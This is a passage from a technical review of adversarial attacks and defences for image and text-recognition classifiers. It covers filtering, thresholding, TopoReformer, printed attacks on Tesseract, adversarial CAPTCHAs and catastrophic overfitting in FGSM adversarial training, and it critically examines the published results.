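Measurements on digits fit this account. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, joined MNIST digits into strings of four and attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network that read 95.87% of the clean strings correctly. They didn't use FGSM. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack in three versions, which limit the largest change to a pixel, the ℓ2 length, or the number of changed pixels (ℓ0). They also used JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels by large amounts. The table gives the share of strings that LeNet read correctly after each kind of processing:

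| Processing | Max norm | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Thresholding | 83.30% | 73.51% | 1.38% | 13.93% |
| Median filter | 12.81% | 0.05% | 17.80% | 24.31% |
| Median filter, then thresholding | 68.99% | 35.13% | 12.81% | 68.99% |
| Smoothing | 28.24% | 0.00% | 24.31% | 43.36% |
| Smoothing, then thresholding | 94.15% | 64.70% | 7.54% | 37.71% |

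Thresholding restored most strings when the attack made small changes to many pixels, as FGSM does. It did little against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, since those changes can cross the threshold.

The exact rates deserve some caution because identical values recur for unrelated attacks and filters. For example, 22.52% appears four times in the full results, which would be very unlikely if each rate came from thousands of separate strings. Shi and colleagues may have calculated the rates from a smaller test on single digits.

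### Smoothing, median filters and JPEG

A smoothing filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If nine neighbouring pixels have independent perturbations of +ε or −ε, the plain average of those perturbations typically has a size of only ε/3. Where neighbouring perturbations have the same sign, averaging does not shrink them.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. On blank paper, a 3×3 filter removes a single dark speck completely, because the other eight pixels are blank. But an FGSM perturbation changes all nine pixels. Before clipping, each is ε above or below the paper's shade, so the middle value is too. The filter merges fine speckle into patches without making it fainter. This may be why the median filter alone helped LeNet more against JSMA and the ℓ0 attack than against the other two.

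Filters also damage the text. Shi and colleagues tried one that replaces each pixel with the lowest value nearby, and LeNet then recognized almost nothing, whichever attack they had used. They don't report LeNet's accuracy on clean strings after filtering, so readers can't separate the filter's effect from the remaining effect of the attack.

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, using larger steps for most of the fine patterns. At a medium quality setting, the steps range from 10 to 121 grey levels. If an FGSM perturbation with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale has random signs and falls on an evenly grey area, each pattern has a typical strength of 16. With a step of 16, about 62% of patterns keep a nonzero strength after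 rounding, but with a step of 99, only about 0.2% do. JPEG therefore removes most of the fine speckle and leaves much of the coarse part of the perturbation.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of image processing on adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16. They reported the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after processing. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, as many as 80% to 90% of the examples from iterative attacks. FGSM examples survived most often, and no kind of processing destroyed all the examples from any attack. The photographs had no large areas of blank paper, so the rates may differ for images of text.

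### An attacker who knows the filter

These tests all used perturbations made without accounting for the processing. An attacker who knows about a smoothing filter can backpropagate through it, just as through resizing. Suppose the filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss changes at rates of +5 and −2 with the two filtered values. An attacker who ignores the filter raises one pixel by ε and lowers the other by ε, which leaves the average unchanged. An attacker who accounts for it raises both, and the loss still increases by about 3ε, compared with 7ε without the filter.

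Thresholding has no useful gradient, so FGSM run directly through it returns the original image. As with thermometer encoding, an attacker can use a smooth approximation in the backward pass. But no gradient can help against a two-valued image when ε is below 0.5, and the approximation is useful only for finding grey pixels worth flipping.

In 2017, Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi combined bit-depth reduction with smoothing in a defence called feature squeezing. Shi and colleagues describe such defences as needing little computation but being easy to break for an attacker with full access. They argue that filtering followed by thresholding is harder to evade on text, because an attack that survives both makes the characters unreadable to people. They give no measurements, but their argument agrees with the proof, since an attacker has to change a black or white pixel by at least half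 the range.

### TopoReformer, a learned filter for characters

A neural network can also learn to clean up the image. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) pass each character through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They train it only on clean images, hoping it will reproduce the character without the perturbation.

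Its training loss adds a term from topology, the study of properties such as connectedness and holes. If one joins every pair of points closer than some distance, and gradually increases that distance, separate clusters merge and loops appear and close. Persistent homology records the distances at which this happens. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A_X^{\pi_X} - A_Z^{\pi_X}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A_Z^{\pi_Z} - A_X^{\pi_Z}\rVert^2\Big)$$

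where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, $A_X$ holds the distances between the images in a training batch, and $A_Z$ holds the distances between their codes. The labels $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Z$ select the distances at which the topology changes.

Each point here is a whole image, so the loss preserves how images are arranged relative to one another and has no direct connection to the loops and strokes inside a letter. Kumar and colleagues say one reason to use the method for text is that it preserves strokes and loops, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

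A second autoencoder, the Reformer, adjusts the cleaned image to suit the classifier. An auxiliary module passes the first autoencoder's code to the Reformer, and in the final version a warm-up phase trains this module before the whole Reformer is trained. The table gives F1 scores under FGSM. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of characters labelled "a" that really are "a") and recall (the share of real "a"s that the classifier finds).

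| Version | MNIST, ε = 0.005 | MNIST, ε = 0.01 | EMNIST, ε = 0.005 | EMNIST, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.87% | 96.61% | 90.83% | 72.59% |
| First autoencoder | 96.86% | 96.63% | 90.48% | 85.47% |
| With Reformer | 97.01% | 96.94% | 90.95% | 89.17% |
| With auxiliary module | 97.60% | 97.21% | 90.49% | 83.60% |
| With warm-up | 97.69% | 97.51% | 90.48% | 84.42% |

The only large gain is on EMNIST letters at ε = 0.01, where the complete system does worse than the version with just the two autoencoders. On MNIST, the attack had little effect even without the defence. The pixel scale isn't stated, but if it runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 changes each pixel by less than three grey levels and is one twenty-fifth of the ε = 0.25 used in 2014.

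At that budget, thresholding would restore every pixel whose value is more than 0.01 from the threshold. Kumar and colleagues don't compare TopoReformer with thresholding, which is much simpler, so their results don't show that black-on-white characters need a learned filter.

They also tested attacks adapted to the defence, again without FGSM. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the gradient averaging that worked against stochastic activation pruning, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the smooth substitution that worked against thermometer encoding. On EMNIST, the defended classifier's F1 was 73.28% under EOT, 12.77% under BPDA and 58.92% under both together. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 90.73%, 15.65% and 64.71%.

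Kumar and colleagues conclude that the system remains effective against EOT and the combined attack. But an attacker can use BPDA alone, so the system should be judged by its lowest score. Surprisingly, the combined attack was much weaker than BPDA alone, which suggests that it was badly tuned. These scores do not apply at ε = 0.01, because Kumar and colleagues increased the strength of the adaptive attacks until the undefended classifier failed, with an F1 below 5% in every case.

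For words, they tested FAWA, a targeted watermark attack that takes many steps. TopoReformer didn't work on whole words, so they cut each word into characters, cleaned the characters separately and put the word back together. They left out the Reformer to keep the system light.

| Recognizer | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Characters right, undefended | Characters right, defended |
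|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.83% | 48.13% | 71.00% |
| Rosetta | 99.83% | 44.08% | 69.66% | 85.98% |
| STAR-Net | 98.92% | 65.17% | 74.52% | 79.81% |
| RARE | 99.92% | 87.67% | 51.25% | 65.18% |
| TRBA | 99.83% | 60.75% | 46.68% | 80.26% |

The attack still made four of the five recognizers output the attacker's chosen word more than half the time. If CRNN's character errors were independent, its 71% character accuracy would mean reading only about 18% of five-letter words correctly. Part of the improvement may also come from cutting up and reassembling the image, which could disturb a perturbation designed for the whole word. Testing this step without the autoencoder would have separated the two effects. The method also depends on finding the boundaries between letters, which whole-word recognizers don't need to do.

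### Printing and photographing

When an attacker prints an adversarial image, the printer, the paper, the lighting and the camera all alter it. To measure the effect, Kurakin and colleagues printed pairs of clean and adversarial photographs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets by hand with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photo and cut out the images. They deliberately left the angle, distance and lighting uncontrolled.

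One set of tests used 102 images chosen at random for each attack and ε. Another, labelled "selected" in the table, used 102 images for which the attack had already worked on the digital file and the network's answers had a confidence of at least 0.8. The ε values are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy on files, random images | Accuracy on photos, random images | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, selected images |
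|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

At ε = 16, printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The least-likely-label attack was by far the strongest on the files and the weakest on the photos, while FGSM was almost as effective on the photos as on the files. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative attacks rely on subtler perturbations that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which the camera easily disturbs. In support of this explanation, iterative examples selected because they fooled the network with high confidence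 were more fragile than randomly chosen ones at ε = 16, perhaps because they depended even more on fine adjustments. As with transfer, FGSM's advantage may also come from changing the image more overall.

Some of the adversarial images that appeared to survive being photographed would have been misclassified without any attack. Among the images selected for FGSM at ε = 16, the network classified every clean file correctly but misclassified 18% of the photos of the clean images. The destruction rate counts an adversarial image as a survivor whenever its photo is misclassified, even if the camera caused the error.

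### Printed text and Tesseract

Unlike the photograph classifier, a text recognizer can return nothing when given a noisy image. Song and Shmatikov found that Tesseract rejects images it treats as low-quality. In a test on 500 images of single words, it rejected more of them as the perturbation grew. This makes an attack with printed images harder, because a perturbation large enough to survive printing and scanning often makes the image too noisy for Tesseract to accept.

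They did succeed with at least one printed word. They included changes of scale in their many-step attack, optimized until the network gave the chosen word a very high confidence score, printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority". The perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 14.3, about five times that of their digital examples, and was visibly noisier. They don't give a success rate for printed words. Tesseract also rejected one digital image with a perturbation length of just 2.34, below the average for every font they attacked, so size isn't the only cause of rejection.

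FGSM's advantage on printed photographs may therefore not carry over to Tesseract. On a word image of 36 by 150 pixels, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 16 has an ℓ2 length of about 9 on Tesseract's scale of −1 to 1, or 6.5 if clipping blocks half of the changes. The perturbations in Song and Shmatikov's digital attacks averaged about 3. The larger perturbation that helps FGSM remain effective through a camera could make Tesseract reject the image, though neither team tested this. Rejection might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the text from being read.

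The thresholding result also holds in a working OCR system. OCRopus, another open-source program, converts each pixel to black or white before recognition. According to Song and Shmatikov, this destroys almost the entire perturbation, and their examples don't transfer to OCRopus.

### CAPTCHAs: the attack as a defence

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people apart from automated programs, often by asking the visitor to type some distorted characters. Adding adversarial noise might let a site stop programs without distorting the characters so much that people struggle too. In this case the site is the attacker, and whoever runs the automated solver can defend against the noise by filtering the image or training a better network.

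A site that perturbs its CAPTCHAs has two advantages over an ordinary attacker. The perturbation can be large, because it doesn't matter if people notice it as long as they can still read the characters. A solver also has to get every character right. If it reads half the characters correctly, and errors are independent, it solves about 6% of four-character CAPTCHAs and 1.6% of six-character ones. But the site doesn't know which network the solver uses, so it has to rely on perturbations transferring from another network.

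Margarita Osadchy and colleagues proposed DeepCAPTCHA, an early system that uses pictures of objects with noise designed to resist filtering. Shi and colleagues consider this noise unsuitable for text.

### Noise in the frequency domain

To counter filtering, Shi and colleagues changed the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Their method computes which high-frequency waves influence the network most, changes those and their neighbours, and transforms the result back into pixels. A mask protects the low frequencies, which carry the basic shape of each character. They adapted JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks in this way.

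Without filtering, no solver solved more than 0.01% of the resulting four-digit CAPTCHAs, including solvers not used to make them. With filtering and thresholding, a maxout network did best, solving 38.52%. A program with that success rate would need fewer than three attempts on average to pass, so these CAPTCHAs only slow down a solver that filters and thresholds the images.

Shi and colleagues credit the frequency domain because changing one wave alters the whole image, which a filter can't easily undo. But the proof above applies to every perturbation, including those made in the frequency domain. To survive thresholding, the noise must move black or white pixels by at least half the range or push grey ones across the threshold. Shi and colleagues note that their method alters the shapes and edges of the characters, which suggests that its changes were larger than those of the ordinary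 attacks. They don't compare the two methods at equal perturbation size, so the benefit of using frequencies is unclear.

They also trained stronger versions of LeNet to solve the CAPTCHAs. Training on adversarial CAPTCHAs made with other networks raised LeNet's success rate from 0% to between 21% and 28%, depending on the attack. When the training set included examples from the network that had actually produced the CAPTCHAs, the rate rose to between 39% and 49%. LeNet reached at most 6.77% with defensive distillation and 12.19% with thermometer encoding.

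For the human test, 125 volunteers each tried five CAPTCHAs of each type, mostly on phones:

| CAPTCHA | Human success, ordinary | Human success, adversarial | Average time, ordinary | Average time, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 92.8% | 88.0% | 8.6 s | 8.6 s |
| 6 digits | 87.2% | 82.2% | 9.7 s | 10.2 s |

The noise reduced the human success rate by about five percentage points. The actual drop may be slightly larger, because everyone did the ordinary CAPTCHAs first and had more practice when they reached the adversarial ones. Most volunteers (67%) found the two types equally difficult.

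### Robust Text CAPTCHA

In *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) disguise each character before computing any gradient. They mix its pixels with those of a wrong character, keeping each pixel of the true character with probability 0.9 and each pixel of the wrong one with probability 0.4, and place the result on a picture. They then run an iterative gradient-sign attack with momentum for ten steps at ε = 0.1. To help the noise transfer, they blur the gradient and average it over several scales of the image.

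They also made CAPTCHAs with plain FGSM, which allows a direct comparison. All the gradients came from ResNet50, and the table gives the share of single characters that other networks read correctly:

| Solver | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | MI-FGSM | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 61% | 68% | 62% | 5% |
| AlexNet | 61% | 70% | 67% | 8% |
| GoogLeNet | 18% | 41% | 34% | 2% |
| VGG19 | 57% | 59% | 57% | 5% |
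| DenseNet169 | 42% | 70% | 63% | 5% |

FGSM blocked these solvers at least as well as the two iterative methods, which is consistent with its good transfer elsewhere. But it would make a poor CAPTCHA, because a LeNet solver that reads 61% of characters would solve about 14% of four-character tests if its errors are independent.

The disguise accounts for part of the advantage of Shao and colleagues' method. The disguise alone reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 98.7% to 19.9%, and the gradient attack alone reduced it to 1.6%, close to the 1.8% expected from guessing among the 55 characters in use.

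Shao and colleagues claim that solvers generally break fewer than one in a million of their CAPTCHAs, but several of their own figures are higher. For four characters, they give AlexNet a success rate of 24 in a million and DenseNet169 about 16 in a million. These rates equal the single-character rates raised to the fourth power, so they appear to have been calculated rather than measured. The single-character rates are all close to multiples of 1/271, which suggests a test set of 271 characters. A solver that reads none of 271 characters could still have a true success rate of around 1%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true, since the characters in one CAPTCHA could share an easy background.

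Simple filtering weakens the claim further, since DenseNet169 recognized 17.7% of characters after a Gaussian blur, up from 6.3% without it. By the same calculation, it would solve about one four-character CAPTCHA in a thousand. AlexNet also recognized 17.7% of characters after adversarial training.

A solver's owner could also pay people to label examples. Shao and colleagues trained six networks on 1,000 labelled characters and tested them on characters with new backgrounds. On average, the networks read between 1.8% and 10.9% of these, though LeNet reached 21.6% on one background. These low rates depend on the site changing its backgrounds regularly. Also, 1,000 labels is a small number for anyone with a commercial reason to break the test.

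Human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, solved 91.25% of 400 four-character CAPTCHAs in an average of 8.5 seconds. Shao and colleagues compare this with 89.8% and 7.5 seconds for ordinary CAPTCHAs in an earlier study, but that study used different people and images, so the comparison is rough.

They also report that solvers still read more than 30% of the CAPTCHAs in a later system from Shi's group. Both studies tested conventional classifiers, and Shao and colleagues also tested two commercial OCR services. Neither study tested a vision-language model, which can draw on far more training data than a network trained on 2,750 characters, so the low rates may not hold for current systems. Shi and colleagues also point out that no perturbation can stop a solver's owner from paying people to answer the CAPTCHAs.

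## Experiments that train models on one-step examples

Adversarial training changes the recognizer by training it on adversarial examples made against its current weights, whereas filtering changes the image before it reaches the recognizer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM partly for use in adversarial training.

### The mixed loss

Their training loss combines the loss on a clean image with the loss on the FGSM version of the same image:

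$$\tilde J(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big)$$

They set α to 0.5, so the two halves count equally. That was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try others. For each batch of images, training takes four steps:

1. Run the clean images forward and backward, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
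2. Use the pixel gradients to make the FGSM images.
3. Run the FGSM images forward and backward to get a second set of weight gradients.
4. Average the two sets and update the weights.

After each update, the attack uses the new weights on the next batch, so the examples are always computed against the current model. Each batch requires two forward-backward passes, a quarter as many as seven-step PGD requires.

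The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the weight update can't account for how the attack will change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations without this problem, such as small rotations of the image towards the gradient. These improved clean accuracy much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

### The 2014 results and the noise controls

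On MNIST, at ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, FGSM training made a maxout network much more resistant to FGSM. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing:

| Training images | Error after FGSM | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, each pixel +ε or −ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, each pixel anywhere from −ε to +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
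| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The earlier linear model with 784 pixels shows why noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. A noisy image would have to be 28 standard deviations from the mean to match the attack, so the model would never be trained on one. About half of the noisy images would be easier to classify than the originals.

FGSM training also improved accuracy on clean digits. The error rate of the original network, with 240 units per layer, fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, overfitted slightly after ordinary training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With FGSM training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs, so the adversarial examples seem to have acted as a regularizer. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for when to stop training, so the adversarial examples may not account for the whole improvement.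 They stopped when the error on adversarial validation images stopped falling, since the clean error had levelled off much earlier. The best previous result on this version of MNIST was 0.79%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.782% average.

The 17.9% error rate measures resistance only to FGSM, and PGD might have caused many more errors. The network was also still overconfident when it was wrong. However, adversarial examples generated from it were weaker against other models, and the ordinary network misclassified only 40.9% of them.

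Adversarial training can perturb a network's hidden layers instead of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when activations had no upper limit, they grew very large during this training, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. This was an early sign that training can defeat the attack without making the network robust. They therefore recommend perturbing the input for such networks.

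### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported that a network trained on FGSM examples can classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They called this label leaking, because FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label and so leaves information about the label in the image, which the network can learn to use.

In the simplest case, two-class logistic regression, the perturbation is −ε sign(w) for every image in class +1 and +ε sign(w) for every image in class −1, so the pattern alone reveals the class. A linear model can't exploit this because the same pattern moves its score toward the wrong class, but a deep network can learn to detect the pattern and give the right answer.

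The remedy is to compute the step from a label that doesn't depend on the true one, such as the network's own prediction or the label it assigns the lowest probability. The perturbation then contains no information that the network couldn't already compute from the clean image. Testers should also use such a label, as Beerens and Higham did with TrOCR when they used its own reading of the clean image.

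Removing the leak doesn't make a network robust. The Inception v3 network that resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones had trained on examples aimed at the least likely label, so the true label can't have leaked in this way.

### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

By 2020, many researchers had tried FGSM training and given it up. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made it work by adding a random start. Their CIFAR-10 classifier trained in 6 minutes and kept 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. Their ImageNet classifier trained in 12 hours and kept 43% at ε = 2/255. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, uses each gradient computation to update both the images and the weights. It took 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet to reach the same accuracies.

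Wong and colleagues also identified the problem that had probably caused earlier attempts to fail, and named it catastrophic overfitting. The model's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. This is more likely when the attack starts from the clean image or takes too large a step, when training runs too long, and with certain learning-rate schedules.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights at least every 100 batches. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, has about 380 batches. The collapse unfolded as follows:

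1. For about 20 epochs, training worked, and accuracy under ten-step PGD reached about 45%.
2. The FGSM direction then began to diverge from the PGD direction. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before robustness changed much.
3. Robustness collapsed within about 75 batches. Between two saved sets of weights, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.
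4. The FGSM examples were now harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. By the end of the epoch, its accuracy under PGD was 0.5%.

Anyone who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would think training was going well. Even a short iterative attack can fail to reveal the collapse, as the collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255.

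In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of different lengths to test a collapsed network that had been trained at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Running FGSM at several values of ε can therefore reveal a possible collapse in any recognizer, and it takes little compute.

### Remedies and how they act

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped training when that accuracy collapsed. This keeps the robustness gained so far but gives up any that further training would have added.

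**Random start.** The attacker first moves each pixel by a random amount $u_i$ between −ε and ε, then takes a gradient-sign step of size α and clips the total change:

$$\delta = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(u + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x+u, y))\big)$$

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion disputed that in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), arguing that the random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it in the region where the linear approximation is accurate. With α = ε, half of the pixels typically reach the limit and the others are spread evenly between no change and ε. The root-mean-square change is then about 0.82ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial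 Training via LAW* (2023), plain FGSM training with a step of 4/255 didn't collapse, which fits this account.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that a random start helps the network recover from collapses. In its main experiment, training without a random start collapsed several times, but a few batches of PGD training restored robustness each time. With a random start and no PGD, training collapsed after about 15,000 batches and did not recover. These results show that a random start isn't necessary if something else restores robustness, but they don't show that a random start works by helping the network recover.

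Whichever account is right, a random start protects the model only temporarily. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts also fail at larger values of ε.

**Gradient alignment.** Their own remedy, GradAlign, acts on the loss surface directly. As You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe it, training maximizes

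$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x J(\theta, x+u, y)\big)$$

where $u$ is a random perturbation. If the gradient points the same way throughout the allowed region, a single step is a good approximation to many steps. The drawback is the computation, because the program has to backpropagate through a gradient. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, GradAlign prevented the collapse and came close to ten-step PGD training. Plain FGSM training without early stopping ended with 0% accuracy under attack, while PGD training reached 50.48%.

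N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws the random start from a range wider than ±ε and doesn't clip the total change back to ε. The size of the change therefore varies from pixel to pixel, and training can't fit the network to one fixed step. If the noise ranges up to 2ε and the step is ε, the root-mean-square change is about 1.53ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM, so shortening the perturbation can't be the only way that random starts prevent the collapse.

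### A comparison under equal conditions

Published results for these remedies are hard to compare because they use different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times for 100 epochs on the same network. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 8/255 for some of them:

| Training method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
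|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

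LIET is meant to prevent the collapse by removing label information during training, which is similar to the remedy for label leaking. NuAT penalizes differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but that depends on which PGD row we use for comparison. They say they applied weight averaging, which smooths the weights over time, to every method, but their table lists PGD with weight averaging in a separate, last row. The fair comparison is therefore with that row, and no one-step method beat its AutoAttack score. LIET came within half a point of it in 37% of the training time, which is still a large saving. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD with weight averaging 19.77%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

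Plain FGSM's accuracy under attack should be close to zero after a collapse, but it scored 37.3% because the benchmark uses the weights from each run that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images, which has the effect of early stopping. The averages also don't show how unstable some methods were. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points under AutoAttack, and NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.6%.

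The benchmark is an independent test of GradAlign and N-FGSM, but not of LIET, which Pan and Yao helped invent. GradAlign did less well in another independent test, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At ε = 16/255, all three GradAlign runs collapsed and ended at 0% accuracy under PGD, as did all three runs with a random start. The weight on the alignment penalty may have been too low for so large an ε, but having to retune it for each ε would make GradAlign less appealing.

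### Three explanations from 2026

Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse as trigger overfitting. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network links it to a particular label. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a similar pattern for each class, and that the network learns to recognize it through a separate pathway. This is close to label leaking, and one of their collapsed networks was likewise more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 47.4% of FGSM images, 39.4% of clean images and no PGD images.

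To test the idea, they added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With this penalty, training with a random start on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 no longer collapsed, and final accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.0% instead of 0%. The penalty as printed depends on the weights only through the sign function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it would have no effect on them. The code presumably uses something smoother. A control that pushed perturbations away from an average over all classes would have shown whether the class pattern matters or whether any disruption of the perturbations helps.

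Pan explains the collapse in terms of the weights. He followed a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back. This accounts better for why the network doesn't recover than for why the drift starts.

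Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. He applied it to a stronger one-step method of his own. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none of the four runs with resets did, and those averaged an AutoAttack score of 50.45%. But the reset was triggered in only one of those four runs, so it can't explain the whole difference. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Resetting didn't work for plain FGSM training, where he had measured the drift, because the running average eventually drifts too.

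Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to curvature combined with a fixed step. If every training example lies about the same distance from its clean image, the network can lower the loss at that distance and leave it high in between. Their method, SORA, measures how much the slope along the step has changed by the end of it. If the slope falls to a fraction $v$ of its original value over a step of $\alpha_0$, a quadratic curve would peak at

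$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}$$

In the earlier one-pixel example, with a loss of δ − 2δ², the slope falls from 1 to 0.6 over the first 0.1. The formula gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, the change that maximizes the loss. SORA uses a running average of $v$ over batches, caps the result, and draws a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel. Both gradients come from computations that one-step training already performs, so the measurement adds almost no computation.

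The three accounts could all be true, since a bent loss surface, a drift in the weights and a learned trigger may be the same event measured in different ways. The best-supported claim is that the input gradient becomes unreliable shortly before robustness collapses. Pan measured this by comparing FGSM with PGD, and Teymourian and colleagues by comparing gradients before and after the step. Several groups have found that a random start only postpones the collapse. But the evidence for each full explanation comes mainly from the team that proposed it, and all of it comes from photographs or other images without text.

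### Text recognizers

Published measurements of a word or line recognizer trained on FGSM or PGD examples are hard to find. Shi and colleagues report the nearest results, from CAPTCHA experiments in which adversarial training raised LeNet's success rate from 0% to as much as 49%. But LeNet classifies single characters, and the attacks took many steps.

Song and Shmatikov give one reason for the gap. A classifier has a limited list of wrong answers, but an OCR system can return any string, which makes it harder to assemble a comprehensive set of adversarial examples for training. This is a serious problem for targeted examples but matters less for untargeted FGSM, which needs only the loss for the correct text. The mixed loss therefore works unchanged with CTC or summed token losses. Tesseract's low tolerance for noise may also make training at a large ε difficult.

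*BusiNet* (2022) used adversarial training to make a network for business documents more robust to unfamiliar noise and damage, rather than to attackers. The network locates text on the page but does not recognize it, and the attack used in training was PGD with an ℓ2 budget.

A loss of clean accuracy could matter more for text than for single digits. When Mądry's group trained on PGD examples, clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for their ordinary network. If a line recognizer's accuracy per character fell by the same amount, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and its errors were independent, the share of 36-character lines it read perfectly would fall from about 75% to 65%. The actual loss could be larger or smaller, and FGSM training improved clean accuracy on MNIST in 2014.

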